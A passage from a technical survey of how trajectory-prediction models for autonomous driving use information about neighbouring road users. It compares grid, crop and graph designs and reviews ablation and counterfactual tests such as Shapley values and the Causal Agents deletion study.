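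Sampling at regular intervals also gives little weight to the moments when neighbours matter most. Suppose a leader slows down, and the driver behind starts to brake 1 second later and brakes for 4 seconds. At ten samples a second, 10 samples fall before the follower reacts, when only the leader's track contains a sign of the coming braking. Another 40 fall while the follower is braking, which its own track shows. A model without neighbours can do reasonably well on those 40, which outnumber the 10 on which an early warning would help. Neither Deo and Trivedi nor Diehl and colleagues report errors separately for the moments before a driver reacts, although the recordings would allow it.

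A large average gain such as the 27% on NGSIM shows that the neighbours' tracks contain a lot of information about what drivers do next in congested traffic. It does not establish that the gain carries over to emergencies, because a model that learns normal car-following may have seen few drivers brake too late.

### Ablations on newer models

Prediction errors have fallen since 2018. A table in *MFTraj* (2024) compares models published from 2016 onwards, and the RMSE on NGSIM at 5 seconds falls from 4.37 m for convolutional social pooling to 2.95 m for the paper's own model. On highD it falls from 3.27 m to 0.56 m. The exact differences are somewhat uncertain because the table collects figures from many papers and lists errors at 5 seconds, while the paper describes a 4-second test horizon for both datasets.

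Researchers now seldom train a model without neighbours. They usually publish ablations, in which they remove one component and retrain the model, but other components may still carry neighbour information. In *MFTraj*, for example, the average error of the single best path on Argoverse was 1.59 m for the full model, 1.71 m without the attention layer, and 1.78 m without both that layer and the interaction module before it. With both removed, the model still received each neighbour's relative position and measures of how closely connected each vehicle was to others, so a version with no neighbours could have a much higher error.

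The effects reported in 2025 were mostly smaller. *SafeCast* (2025) lost 4.74% in accuracy on NGSIM without the spatial encoder in its safety module, and at least 10.73% on long-term predictions without the module that estimates drivers' intentions. In *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction*, removing the specialised networks that compute messages between vehicles raised the best-of-six average error on Argoverse by 0.013 m, from 0.721 m. Removing the part that separates each vehicle's own smooth motion from its short-term variations raised it by a similar amount, 0.015 m.

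These figures measure the effect of the last refinement to a module that still works without it, so they are not evidence that neighbours matter less than they did in 2018. The Argoverse figures also cover a horizon of only 3 seconds, and the 2018 results show that neighbours help less at short horizons. The closest recent equivalent to the original test is Bhattacharyya and colleagues' 11%, from a model that also had a map and so had less left to learn from other vehicles.

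Diehl and colleagues found that using eight neighbours was better than using all of them, and there is a similar result on Waymo's much larger dataset. *IMPACT* (2025) classifies the road users around the target as yielding, overtaking, nearby or ignorable, and its decoder uses only the first three groups. This selection lowered the best-of-several average error to 0.569 m and gave a better precision score than using everyone in the scene.

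## Controlled comparisons of convolution and graph models

A fair comparison of convolution and graph models has to change only the part that handles the neighbours. *Context-aware Attention-based Gaussian Mixture Models for Vehicular Trajectory Prediction* (2026) lists the average error of the closest of ten predicted paths for models tested on nuScenes. CoverNet, which draws the scene as an image and runs convolutions over it, has an error of 1.57 m, while several graph-based models have errors between 0.87 m and 1.12 m. These models also differ in size, date and training method, any of which could account for the gap.

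### One backbone, two ways to handle neighbours

In *Convolutions for Spatial Interaction Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled comparison of convolution and graph models at the self-driving company Aurora. They used 19,000 scenes of 25 seconds from several North American cities and kept 5,000 for testing. The test scenes come from different places than the training scenes, so a model cannot do well by memorising where the parked cars are. The test moments are 2 seconds apart, which avoids most of the near-identical samples found in tests on NGSIM.

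These models start from sensor data instead of tracks. The input is the last ten lidar sweeps, taken 0.1 seconds apart, and a map, all drawn on a grid seen from above. A convolutional network, the backbone, turns this into a feature map, a grid of squares 0.625 m wide with 256 learned numbers in each. The model detects the vehicles from the feature map and predicts three paths for each one over the next 4 seconds, one each for turning left, turning right and going straight.

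Every model has the same backbone and training settings. They differ in what happens between the feature map and the predicted paths.

- **Convolutional module.** The model cuts a square, the crop, out of the feature map around each vehicle and turns it so that the vehicle always points the same way. A small convolutional network then shrinks the crop to one vector of 256 numbers.
- **Graph.** Each vehicle becomes a node that starts with this vector, and edges run both ways between every pair of vehicles. A message combines the two vehicles' vectors with their relative position and heading. Each node keeps the largest value of each entry across its messages and uses the result to update its vector.

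Su and colleagues could vary the size of the crop. With a crop of zero, the module receives only the square at the vehicle's own position, so almost all its information about neighbours is what the backbone has already mixed into that square. A graph added to this model has to supply any further information about them.

### Two overlap rates

Su and colleagues measured displacement error at 4 seconds and how often the most probable predicted paths overlap another object. They counted an overlap if the area shared by the two objects exceeded 5% of the smaller one's area at any moment in the 4 seconds. They chose 5% because the labelled boxes are slightly too large, so even the recorded paths overlap a little.

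The *actor–actor overlap rate* is the percentage of predicted paths that overlap with the predicted path of another detected vehicle. The *actor–static overlap rate* is the percentage that overlap with the recorded position of an object moving at less than 0.2 m/s, such as a parked car, a standing pedestrian or a construction fence. A model that detected fewer vehicles would have fewer paths that could overlap, so Su and colleagues set every detector to find 80% of the vehicles.

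The recordings contain no collisions, so a predicted overlap is nearly always a mistake. A prediction without overlap can still be wrong, however. In the car-following example, a model that predicted an emergency stop by the rear driver would have no overlap but a large displacement error, so the two measures have to be read together.

The actor–actor rate also has a weakness, because it compares paths that the model chose separately for each vehicle. Suppose two cars reach a junction together and the model separately gives each a 60% chance of going first. Only one can go first, but the most probable path for each is to go first, so the two paths overlap even though neither prediction is unreasonable by itself.

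### What the crop and the graph each contributed

The displacement error and both overlap rates fell as the crop grew to about 60 m (50 m ahead of the vehicle and 10 m behind), then levelled off. With the size fixed at 60 m, moving the crop forward reduced overlaps slightly even after the displacement error had stopped falling. The best size probably depends on speed, since a car at 15 m/s covers 60 m in the 4-second prediction, and a motorway would need a longer crop. *SparScene* (2025) reports a similar limit for a graph. Linking vehicles to more distant lane segments improved accuracy up to a radius of about 10 m, but a larger radius enlarged the graph without improving accuracy.

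With a crop of zero, turning the frame to the vehicle's heading cut the displacement error considerably but hardly changed the overlap rates. A vehicle's path is easier to learn when "forward" always means the same direction, but a single square contains little information about other vehicles. With larger crops, turning the frame improved both measures. A lower displacement error is therefore weak evidence that a model handles interaction better.

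With no crop, adding the graph cut overlaps with vehicles by 42%. It also cut overlaps with static objects other than vehicles by 24%, although the graph has no nodes for those objects. Su and colleagues suggest that a path that avoids a vehicle often also avoids objects beside it. Removing either the vehicles' vectors or their relative positions from the messages made the results much worse in this no-crop setting.

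The graph helped less as the crop grew. To find the source of its small remaining advantage, Su and colleagues trained a version with the edges removed, which has all the graph's layers but passes no messages. With large crops it did as well as the complete graph, so the remaining advantage came from the extra layers.

Most of these results appear only as curves, but Su and colleagues give numerical values for three models they trained on a third of the data.

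| Model | Displacement error (m) | Actor–actor overlap (%) | Actor–static overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no crop or graph | 0.818 | 3.26 | 1.22 |
| Graph, no crop | 0.714 | 1.70 | 0.66 |
| 80 m crop, no graph | 0.641 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The graph removed 48% of the baseline's actor–actor overlaps and the crop removed 68%. Su and colleagues trained the 80 m model four times on the full data, and its displacement error varied by about 0.004 m and its overlap rates by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. The gaps in the table are far larger. The team trained every other model only once, so the near-ties between models with large crops are less certain.

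### Penalising overlaps during training

Su and colleagues also tested an *interaction loss*, an extra training penalty for predicted paths that run into static objects. It approximates each vehicle by three circles inside its outline:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{col}} = \frac{1}{3VH}\sum_{v}\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\sum_{l=1}^{3}\max\left(0,\; R_{vl} - d_{vntl}\right)$$

Here $V$ is the number of vehicles, $H$ the number of future time steps, $R_{vl}$ the radius of circle $l$ of vehicle $v$, and $d_{vntl}$ the distance from the circle's centre to obstacle $n$ at step $t$. The distance is negative if the centre is inside the obstacle. A circle of radius 0.9 m whose centre is 2 m from a parked car adds nothing to the sum. It adds 0.4 if the centre is 0.5 m from the car, and 1.1 if the centre is 0.2 m inside it. The penalty grows with the depth of the overlap, so training pushes the predicted path away from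 the obstacle.

The penalty leaves out moving vehicles, because two of them can have several plausible futures and it is unclear which overlaps to penalise. It still reduced overlaps between predicted paths, mostly in models with small crops, because large crops left fewer overlaps to penalise. It changed the displacement error only in convolutional models with small crops.

An overlap rate is harder to interpret after this kind of training, because a model can learn to keep its predicted paths clear of obstacles without getting better at predicting what drivers do. Displacement error did not change in most of the models, which is consistent with this.

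### Computing time

The backbone and the surrounding processing took 45.6 ms per frame on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card. The convolutional module added 5.2 ms with no crop and 8.1 ms with an 80 m crop, and the graph added a further 46.9 ms. A graph model without a crop therefore takes about 98 ms in total, nearly all of the 100 ms between lidar sweeps, while a convolutional model with an 80 m crop takes about 54 ms.

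This is the computational load of one graph design on an old graphics card. The design computes a separate message in each direction between every pair of vehicles, so a scene with 50 vehicles needs 2,450 messages, each from a small neural network. Transformer attention suits graphics processors much better.

### Why a fine grid succeeds where a coarse one fails

The crop is also a grid, but its success does not necessarily contradict the faults of grid pooling described earlier, because its cells are smaller and hold different information. Deo and Trivedi's cells are 4.6 m long and as wide as a lane, and each holds one vector that summarises one car's track. The crop's squares are 1.25 m wide, resampled from 0.625 m squares in the feature map, and each holds numbers that the backbone computed from the lidar returns and the map around that spot.

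A lorry 16.5 m long covers about 13 squares of the crop from end to end, so the crop shows where its rear bumper is. The crop can also represent a car crossing from the side, because the squares do not follow lanes. Small movements change the input gradually, since the model interpolates between squares when it makes the crop. The crop includes the target vehicle, whereas the social tensor contains only its neighbours.

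In the measurements, fine grids add little running time, even though a 60 m crop holds about 590,000 numbers, over 200 times as many as Deo and Trivedi's social tensor. The backbone computes the feature map once for all vehicles, and graphics processors run convolutions very efficiently.

The crop's outer edge remains a problem. In the earlier example of a fast car approaching a slow queue, a crop reaching 50 m ahead would not include the queue until the gap was about 45 m. A driver still closing at 25 m/s would then have to brake at almost 7 m/s², close to the physical limit. The cutoff is probably less sharp in practice, because the backbone mixes some information from further away into each square.

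### An earlier result that points the other way

Casas, Gulino and colleagues (2019) had already compared coarse grid pooling with a graph on the same backbone in *SPAGNN*, the model whose graph design Su and colleagues copied. They first gave the two social pooling methods tracks from an automatic tracker, then replaced the tracks with features from their own backbone. On private recordings from North American cities, they measured how many predicted paths per thousand collided with another predicted path within 3 seconds.

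| Model | Input | Collisions per 1,000 paths | Position error at 3 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | tracks | 16.31 | 6.07 |
| Convolutional social pooling | tracks | 20.78 | 2.82 |
| Social LSTM | backbone features | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Convolutional social pooling | backbone features | 4.47 | 1.14 |
| SPAGNN (graph) | backbone features | 0.42 | 0.96 |

Changing the input made the largest difference, which supports the view that sensor features matter more than the choice between a grid and a graph. Part of that difference must come from tracking errors, though, and the tracks covered at most 1 second. With the same backbone features, convolutional social pooling still had ten times the graph model's collision rate, although its position error was only 19% higher. One vector per car in a coarse cell seems to be a poor representation even when the vector comes from good sensor data.

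Su and colleagues' conclusion is harder to reconcile with Casas and colleagues' other experiment. Their model also takes a crop around each vehicle, 41 m long and 25 m wide. With the crop alone, the collision rate was 2.23 per thousand, and adding the complete graph lowered it to 0.78. A graph whose messages contained no positions had a rate of 2.91, worse than no graph, so extra layers do not explain the improvement.

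The crop's size probably explains part of the disagreement. It reached only 31 m ahead, and Su and colleagues also found that a graph still helped when the crop was small. The messages in *SPAGNN* also include each neighbour's predicted path and are passed over three rounds, while Su and colleagues mostly used one round and sent only the vehicles' vectors and relative poses. When Casas and colleagues removed the predicted paths and kept the relative boxes, the rate was 1.32. Su and colleagues therefore showed that a large crop can replace one kind of graph, but a graph that exchanges predicted paths might still help.

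Su and colleagues' result has other limits. Their data are private, and about 80% of the moving vehicles were driving straight on. They left out pedestrians and cyclists, whose labelled boxes often overlap for legitimate reasons. On the public nuScenes dataset, they report an error of 1.04 m at 3 seconds, against 1.45 m for *SPAGNN*, but this compares complete models and does not measure overlaps.

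Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on public data. Researchers have moved towards attention, partly because an image of the scene has a fixed extent and can leave out important distant elements, as *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains.

### The nearest thing to a replication

For *MTP-GO*, Westny, Oskarsson and colleagues (2023) retrained several earlier models on the same inputs, using German drone recordings of motorways (highD) and roundabouts (rounD). An LSTM without neighbours had an average error over 5 seconds of 0.57 m on highD and 1.46 m on rounD. Convolutional social pooling had errors of 0.39 m and 1.19 m, and a graph network with a similar recurrent decoder had 0.40 m and 1.13 m. The convolutional and graph models were nearly equal on motorways, and the graph model's error was about 5% lower on roundabouts.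 This agrees with Su and colleagues, but the comparison measures only displacement error and uses the coarse grid.

Westny and colleagues' own graph model did better, with an error of 0.92 m on rounD in its best version, but it also has a learned model of vehicle motion. To isolate the graph's effect, they removed all its edges and trained each version ten times. The average error rose from 0.28 m to 0.30 m on highD and from 0.99 m to 1.13 m on rounD, with margins of 0.02 m or less. Messages between vehicles thus helped on highways and helped more on roundabouts, where drivers have to give way.

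The choice of graph layer also mattered more on rounD than on highD. Across eight variants, the average error ranged from 0.27 m to 0.32 m on highD, but from 0.97 m to 1.86 m on rounD. Plain graph convolution was the worst on rounD, and the layers with separate weights for the target vehicle's own state were the best, as Diehl and colleagues had found on a motorway. Removing the distance weights from plain graph convolution raised its error on rounD to 5.61 m, presumably because a car on the far side of the roundabout then counts as much as one about to pull out. A comparison that uses one graph design, as Su and colleagues' does, may therefore be a poor guide to graph models in general.

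### Nineteen graph layers on one roundabout

*A Comparative Study of Graph Neural Network Layer Selection for Interaction Modelling* (Daoud and El-Darieby, June 2026) extended this kind of comparison to 19 layer types. Its model uses spatial links to connect road users within 30 m of each other and temporal links to connect each road user to itself in the next frame. Starting with graph convolution for both kinds of link, Daoud and El-Darieby swapped in each of the 18 other layers for the spatial links, then for the temporal links, then for both, which makes 55 combinations including the original.

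The average error over 5 seconds was 1.89 m for the baseline and 1.10 m for the best combination, which used Chebyshev layers throughout. A Chebyshev layer collects information from nodes several links away in one step, using separate weights for each number of links. The target vehicle is zero links from itself, so it also gets its own weights. Some elaborate layers did worse than the baseline, and the worst combination had an error of 2.62 m.

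The study also compares summing with averaging on traffic graphs, whereas earlier experiments had compared them only on other kinds of graph. For the spatial links, a layer that sums its neighbours had an error of 1.47 m, and a similar layer that averages them had an error of 1.70 m. For the temporal links, the sum had the larger error, at 1.69 m against 1.58 m for the average. A road user has only about one temporal link, and the sum and average of a single item are the same, so this 0.11 m difference is probably chance.

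That gives a rough idea of how noisy the results are. The five best combinations lie between 1.10 m and 1.20 m, too close together to rank. The whole dataset is also only about 5,400 frames at five per second, or 18 minutes at a single roundabout, and the test set is a tenth of that. Daoud and El-Darieby report neither overlaps nor computing cost, so their ranking does not show whether the best layers are worth using in a car.

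### Replacing learned attention with a formula

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Interaction Modeling for Trajectory Prediction via Agent Selection and Physical Coefficient*, asked whether a network needs to learn which neighbours matter. Their model, ASPILin, uses at most four neighbours: the nearest vehicle ahead in the target's lane, the nearest ahead and the nearest behind in the lane the target is about to enter, and the nearest vehicle ahead that is about to merge into the target's lane. A small network that takes no neighbours as input predicts the future lanes.

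A formula then replaces the attention score. For each neighbour it computes

$$c = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{d - d_{+} + \epsilon}{\tau + \epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the present distance, $d_+$ the smallest distance the two vehicles would reach if both kept their present acceleration, $\tau$ the time until then, and $\epsilon$ equals 1. Dividing each $c$ by the sum over the neighbours gives the weights. Like time to collision, a common surrogate safety measure, the formula depends on how fast the gap is closing.

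In the car-following example, the leader is 24.5 m away and the centres would meet after 4.9 seconds, so $c$ is $(1/24.5) \times (25.5/5.9)$, or 0.176. A car 24.5 m behind that is falling back is already at its closest, so its $c$ is $1/24.5$, or 0.041. If these are the only neighbours, the leader gets a weight of 0.81, whereas weighting by distance alone would give each car 0.5.

Huang and colleagues varied the choice of neighbours and the weights separately. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of six predicted paths, over 3 seconds on INTERACTION and 6 seconds on CitySim, a set of drone recordings.

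| Neighbours | Weights | INTERACTION | CitySim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All within range | learned | 0.095 | 0.983 |
| Four closest | learned | 0.092 | 0.994 |
| Four chosen by lane | learned | 0.090 | 0.951 |
| Four chosen by lane | formula | 0.073 | 0.924 |
| Four chosen by lane, at every past moment | learned | 0.088 | 0.935 |
| Four chosen by lane, at every past moment | formula | 0.069 | 0.901 |

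Most of the gain on INTERACTION came from the formula. Learned attention could in principle have produced the same weights, since its inputs included the positions, speeds and accelerations, but evidently it did not. The gain from the first row to the last is 27%, but that is less than 3 cm. On CitySim it is about 8%.

These are validation figures. On INTERACTION's official test set, which includes unfamiliar locations, the full model's error was 0.170 m, more than twice the validation error, and another model did slightly better. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their simplified map encoder. They did not repeat the comparison of weights on the test set, so the formula's advantage may not hold in unfamiliar locations. The method also needs lanes and leaves out traffic signals.

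On highD, ASPILin had an RMSE of 0.43 m at 5 seconds, compared with 0.54 m for the version without neighbours. This is a 20% lower error on the dataset where Diehl and colleagues found no gain from including neighbours, although ASPILin also has three times as many parameters as the version without them.

The timings are relevant to Su and colleagues' case against graphs. On an RTX 4090, a newer card, the network with learned attention took 0.51 ms on INTERACTION and the network with the formula took 0.24 ms. Choosing the neighbours took far longer, at 22.3 ms for all those within range and 8.5 ms for the four chosen by lane. Passing information between vehicles can therefore be very fast, and preparing the data may be the slow part.

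### Transfer to unseen roundabouts

The results so far give little evidence of how well a graph model predicts on a new road layout. Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo (2021), in *SCOUT*, used a graph attention network that links road users within 20 m. They trained one version on recordings of German junctions and tested it on the rounD roundabout recordings without further training. Its average error was 1.38 m and its final error 3.45 m, compared with 1.22 m and 2.55 m for a version trained on roundabouts.

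The average error rose by 13% and the final error by 35%, so the transferred model's errors were mainly towards the end of the path. It did better than the roundabout-trained model on small roundabouts, where paths are straighter, and worse on large ones. The roundabout-trained model had about half as many training sequences, so the comparison probably understates how much accuracy is lost in transfer. When a model was transferred from roundabouts to a junction, the final error nearly doubled, from 0.52 m to 1.02 m.

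Carrasco and colleagues also tested their model on a junction they had left out of training. Its average error there was 0.56 m, which they describe as better than all their baselines. That error is lower than the baselines' averages over four junctions, but two baselines had lower errors on the held-out junction itself (0.28 m and 0.37 m), having trained on recordings from it. *SCOUT* shows that a graph model can work on a new layout with some loss of accuracy, but not whether a grid model would lose more, because no grid model went through the same test.

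When Carrasco and colleagues replaced the network's learned attention with fixed weights based on inverse distance, the error rose by 37%. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in ASPILin's formula, whose error on INTERACTION was 0.092 m with only the distance term and 0.069 m with the closing term as well. A fixed formula can evidently replace learned attention, but only if it accounts for how quickly two vehicles are approaching each other.

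## Tests of whether trained models use their neighbours

Retraining a model without neighbours measures how much useful information the neighbours' tracks contain, but not how a particular trained model uses that information. To test this, researchers keep the trained weights fixed, remove neighbours from the input or add new ones, and measure how the predictions change. This can isolate the effect of one neighbour in one scene.

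In most designs, researchers can easily remove a neighbour by zeroing its cell in a grid or deleting its edges in a graph, but the altered scene may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the target vehicle is waiting behind a queue at a red light and the researchers delete the queue. The input now shows a stationary car on an empty road, and such cars were usually parked in the training data. If the model predicts that the car will stay put, the error is weak evidence of how well the model had accounted for the queue.

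### Shapley values and the social interaction score

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, tried to measure how much each neighbour contributes to a model's accuracy. Deleting neighbours one at a time gives misleading results when several carry the same information. Suppose the error is 3 m with no neighbours, 2 m with only the leader, 2.2 m with only the car in front of the leader, and 2 m with both, because either car shows that traffic is slowing. Deleting the further car from the full scene changes nothing and deleting the leader adds only 0.2 m, but deleting both adds 1 m.

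Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could be added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[\nu(B_\pi) - \nu(B_\pi + i)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ inputs, and $B_\pi$ is the group of inputs that come before input $i$ in that order. $\nu(B_\pi)$ is the model's error when it receives only that group, and $\nu(B_\pi + i)$ is its error when it also receives input $i$. A positive value means that input $i$ reduces the error. In the example, the leader reduces the error by 1 m if it comes first and by 0.2 m if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.6 m. The other car reduces it by 0.8 m if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.4 m. The two values add up to the full 1 m reduction from both cars.

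Makansi and colleagues also treat the target vehicle's own past as an input, and remove it by replacing it with a stationary track. Their social interaction score for a dataset is the largest Shapley value among the neighbours in each scene, averaged over all scenes. They use the largest value because usually only a few neighbours matter.

They also added a random road user to each scene, taken from another scene or another time. This road user cannot have influenced the target, so its Shapley value should be close to zero. If a model makes good use of real neighbours, their values should be clearly higher.

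They applied these tests mainly to Trajectron++, a graph model with LSTM encoders, and to their own variant of it. Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of the same type into one node, whereas the variant gives each neighbour its own edge and has a deeper encoder for the target's past. The table gives the average error of the predicted path closest to the true one, with and without neighbours, using the same trained weights.

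| Recordings | Trajectron++, with | Trajectron++, without | Variant, with | Variant, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stanford campus, drone video | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| City driving (nuScenes) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Basketball games (SportVU) | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

On nuScenes, removing every neighbour left the error of Trajectron++ at 0.49 m and slightly improved its negative log-likelihood, from 0.52 to 0.50. The social interaction score was close to zero on the first three datasets, and a random road user scored about the same as the real neighbours. The variant roughly halved the error on nuScenes but did just as well without neighbours, so its advantage there came from the target's own track.

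The basketball result shows that the method can detect when a model uses neighbours. Players react to each other constantly, and removing the other players and the ball raised the error of Trajectron++ by 36%. Real neighbours also scored much higher than random ones.

In the same rows, the variant and Trajectron++ are almost equally accurate on basketball with neighbours present, but removing the neighbours worsens the variant's score by 2.71 and Trajectron++'s by only 1.76. The neighbours contain the same information in both cases, so the test is limited to measuring how much a model relies on them, which can differ a lot between equally accurate models.

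Makansi and colleagues caution that a score of zero does not prove that neighbours have no influence on the target, because the model may have failed to learn an influence that exists. A zero score points to a fault in the model only if other evidence shows that the influence is real. A positive score suggests influence only if nothing outside the data affects both road users. This condition fails when two cars set off at the same green light. They also note that removing an input can measure the strength of an influence poorly, and that replacing it with a random one is sometimes better. Both methods led to the same conclusions on the basketball data.

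### Deleting road users that do not matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) at Google and Waymo tested whether predictions stay the same when irrelevant road users are removed. To separate influential road users from irrelevant ones, they had people label anyone in Waymo's validation recordings whose presence would affect how a human driver drove the recording car. Five people labelled each scene, with instructions to include a road user if in doubt, and a road user counted as influential if at least one of them chose it.

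Even by this generous standard, on average only 13% of road users were influential. The influential ones were a mean of 28.4 m from the car, against 49.4 m for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to be influential than cars or pedestrians, probably because they share the road with cars, while many cars are parked and many pedestrians are on pavements.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted everyone else and had three leading models predict the recording car's path. For each scene they took the absolute change in the best-of-six average error, so that improvements in some scenes could not cancel out losses in others. The first two columns give the error over the whole dataset in metres.

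| Model | Error, full scene | Error, irrelevant road users deleted | Average change per scene | Change relative to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The overall error rose by 3% to 6%, far less than the average change per scene. Most scenes hardly changed, but a few changed by more than 1 m, some by as much as 8 m, which raised that average.

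Deleting the influential road users instead should have had a far larger effect, because the driver would have behaved differently without them, but it shifted the error only slightly more, by 27% to 41%. This is partly because far more road users are irrelevant than influential. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the influential ones had nearly three times the effect (0.145 m against 0.051 m, averaged over six versions of the models). The models could therefore tell the two groups apart to some extent.

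MultiPath++ predicted 42.7% of scenes better after the influential road users were deleted. This is surprising because the recorded path is the driver's response to those road users, so deleting them should make the path harder to predict.

Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that the models learned coincidences in the training data, such as the number of parked cars in a distant car park. A version of MultiPath++ that they trained for too long was more sensitive to deletions, which supports this. Another is that scenes with few road users were rare in training. The models may also have used other vehicles to work out where the road runs, although they had a detailed map as input. After one deletion, some of the predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road.

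Attention might also contribute, since deleting a neighbour raises the weights of the remaining ones. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because MultiPath++, the most sensitive of the three models, is built on LSTMs.

MultiPath++ was less sensitive to the deletions when it was trained on more data. Its error changed by 25% on average with the full dataset, compared with 37% with a tenth of the data. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the average change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m and the ordinary error from 0.900 m to 0.819 m. In a separate experiment, deleting road users that the labellers had marked as irrelevant during training reduced the change from 0.150 m to 0.138 m, but only from 38% to 37% as a percentage of the error.

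### How a small average gain can hide large reactions

Makansi and colleagues found that deleting every neighbour changed almost nothing, while Roelofs and colleagues found that deleting irrelevant ones changed a great deal. Part of the difference lies in what they averaged. For MultiPath++, deleting irrelevant road users raised the overall error by 0.019 m, but the average size of the change per scene, counting rises and falls alike, was 0.141 m. These figures imply that the scenes that got worse added 0.080 m to the overall error and the scenes that got better took away 0.061 m. Someone who looked only at the overall error might conclude that the model hardly used those road users. A model can therefore gain little from its neighbours on average and still react strongly to irrelevant ones.

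This does not fully explain the result on nuScenes. The social interaction score there was close to zero even though it uses only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so harmful neighbours cannot cancel out helpful ones. Trajectron++ apparently made little use of any neighbour on that dataset. The models that Roelofs and colleagues tested are newer and learned from a much larger dataset, which Waymo had searched for interactions. The earlier model probably ignored its neighbours for the most part, while the later ones probably responded to them without reliably separating the relevant ones from the rest.

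### Learning influence from a simulator

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, argue that the labels and the deletion test are both flawed. The labelling instructions did not require labellers to follow chains of influence. If the recording car is behind a queue of five cars, labellers need only mark the nearest one. Deleting the other four leaves the nearest car stopped with nothing ahead of it. A good model might well predict that this car will drive off and the recording car will follow, so a changed prediction in such scenes is not a mistake.

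The test also deletes all the irrelevant road users at once, although each was labelled individually. Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrian crowds and found that a pedestrian often changed course when more than two individually irrelevant neighbours were removed together.

A simulator can rerun a scene without one person, which is impossible in real traffic. Rahimi and colleagues removed each neighbour in turn from simulated scenes of 8 to 18 pedestrians who avoid collisions by a fixed rule. They defined a neighbour's influence as the average distance between the target's paths with and without that neighbour. They classed the influence as indirect if it was large but the neighbour was never in the target's field of view, because the neighbour must have affected the target through someone else.

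They then trained six prediction models on the simulated scenes and compared the influence implied by each model's predictions with the true influence. The average error was 0.02 to 0.05 m for irrelevant neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 m for direct influence and 0.35 to 0.72 m for indirect influence. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent models are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours and that their main weakness is underestimating the effect of influential ones, particularly indirect ones.

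The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. The true influence of an irrelevant neighbour is close to zero, so a model that ignored everyone would get a perfect score on that measure. Prediction error was also a poor guide to how well a model captured influence. The model with the lowest prediction error, 0.237 m, had the largest error on direct influence, 0.723 m, while another model with a prediction error of 0.307 m had an influence error of 0.330 m.

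Rahimi and colleagues used the simulated influences as an extra training task.

1. The encoder, which turns a scene into a vector, encodes the full simulated scene and the same scene without neighbour $i$. The distance $d_i$ between the two vectors is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 if they point in the same direction.
2. For two neighbours where $i$ has less influence than $j$, training adds the penalty $\max(0,\; d_i - d_j + m)$, where $m$ is a small margin.
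3. The model trains on this task and on ordinary prediction from real recordings at the same time.

Suppose removing $i$ shifts the target's path by 0.1 m, removing $j$ shifts it by 0.8 m, and the margin is 0.1. If $d_i$ is 0.30 and $d_j$ is 0.25, the order is wrong because $j$ has more influence, and the penalty is 0.15. If $d_i$ falls to 0.05, the penalty is zero. This teaches the model to change its representation most when an important neighbour disappears, without influence labels for the real recordings.

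On the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings, training with the ranking task reduced the average error from 0.517 m to 0.494 m with all the real data and from 0.539 m to 0.516 m with a quarter of it. The new method was therefore as accurate with a quarter of the data as ordinary training was with all of it. Adding simulated scenes without the ranking task gave errors of 0.507 m and 0.542 m respectively, so the ranking task helped beyond the extra scenes. On basketball data, the new method reduced the error by about 3%.

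The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and they came from a simulator that predicts real pedestrians badly by itself, with an error of 1.28 m. They do not show that the model learned who influences whom in real crowds, because the real recordings have no labels for this. Rahimi and colleagues did not test vehicles. Drivers follow lanes and traffic rules, so a simulator of traffic would need to reproduce merging and giving way.

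### Newer models

Jost and colleagues repeated both kinds of test in 2026 on five newer models. They trained QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR, EDA and BeTop on Waymo's data. They used three random seeds for BeTop, which predicts two vehicles' trajectories jointly, and five for each of the other models. Because a scene with 24 road users has about 17 million subsets to evaluate, they estimated each neighbour's Shapley value from random orderings of the neighbours.

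They compared the best-of-several average error, in metres, in three conditions. For BeTop, "none" means that only the two target vehicles remain.

| Model | All neighbours | Only those that helped | None | Increase from all to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 6% |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 8% |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 28% |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 25% |
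| BeTop | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 24% |

Makansi and colleagues found that information about neighbours gave no benefit. That no longer holds, though the benefit is still small on nuScenes. It is much larger on Waymo's data, where the scenes contain more interaction and the predictions extend to 8 seconds instead of 6. Some of the measured benefit may only reflect how unfamiliar empty scenes are to these models.

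Jost and colleagues stress that many neighbours made the predictions worse. On nuScenes, QEANet's error was 9% lower with only the helpful neighbours than with all of them. But Jost and colleagues identified the helpful neighbours afterwards, using the recorded future. Keeping only the neighbours that happened to help would reduce the error even if every neighbour's effect were random. For MTR and EDA, the selection made almost no difference to the average error.

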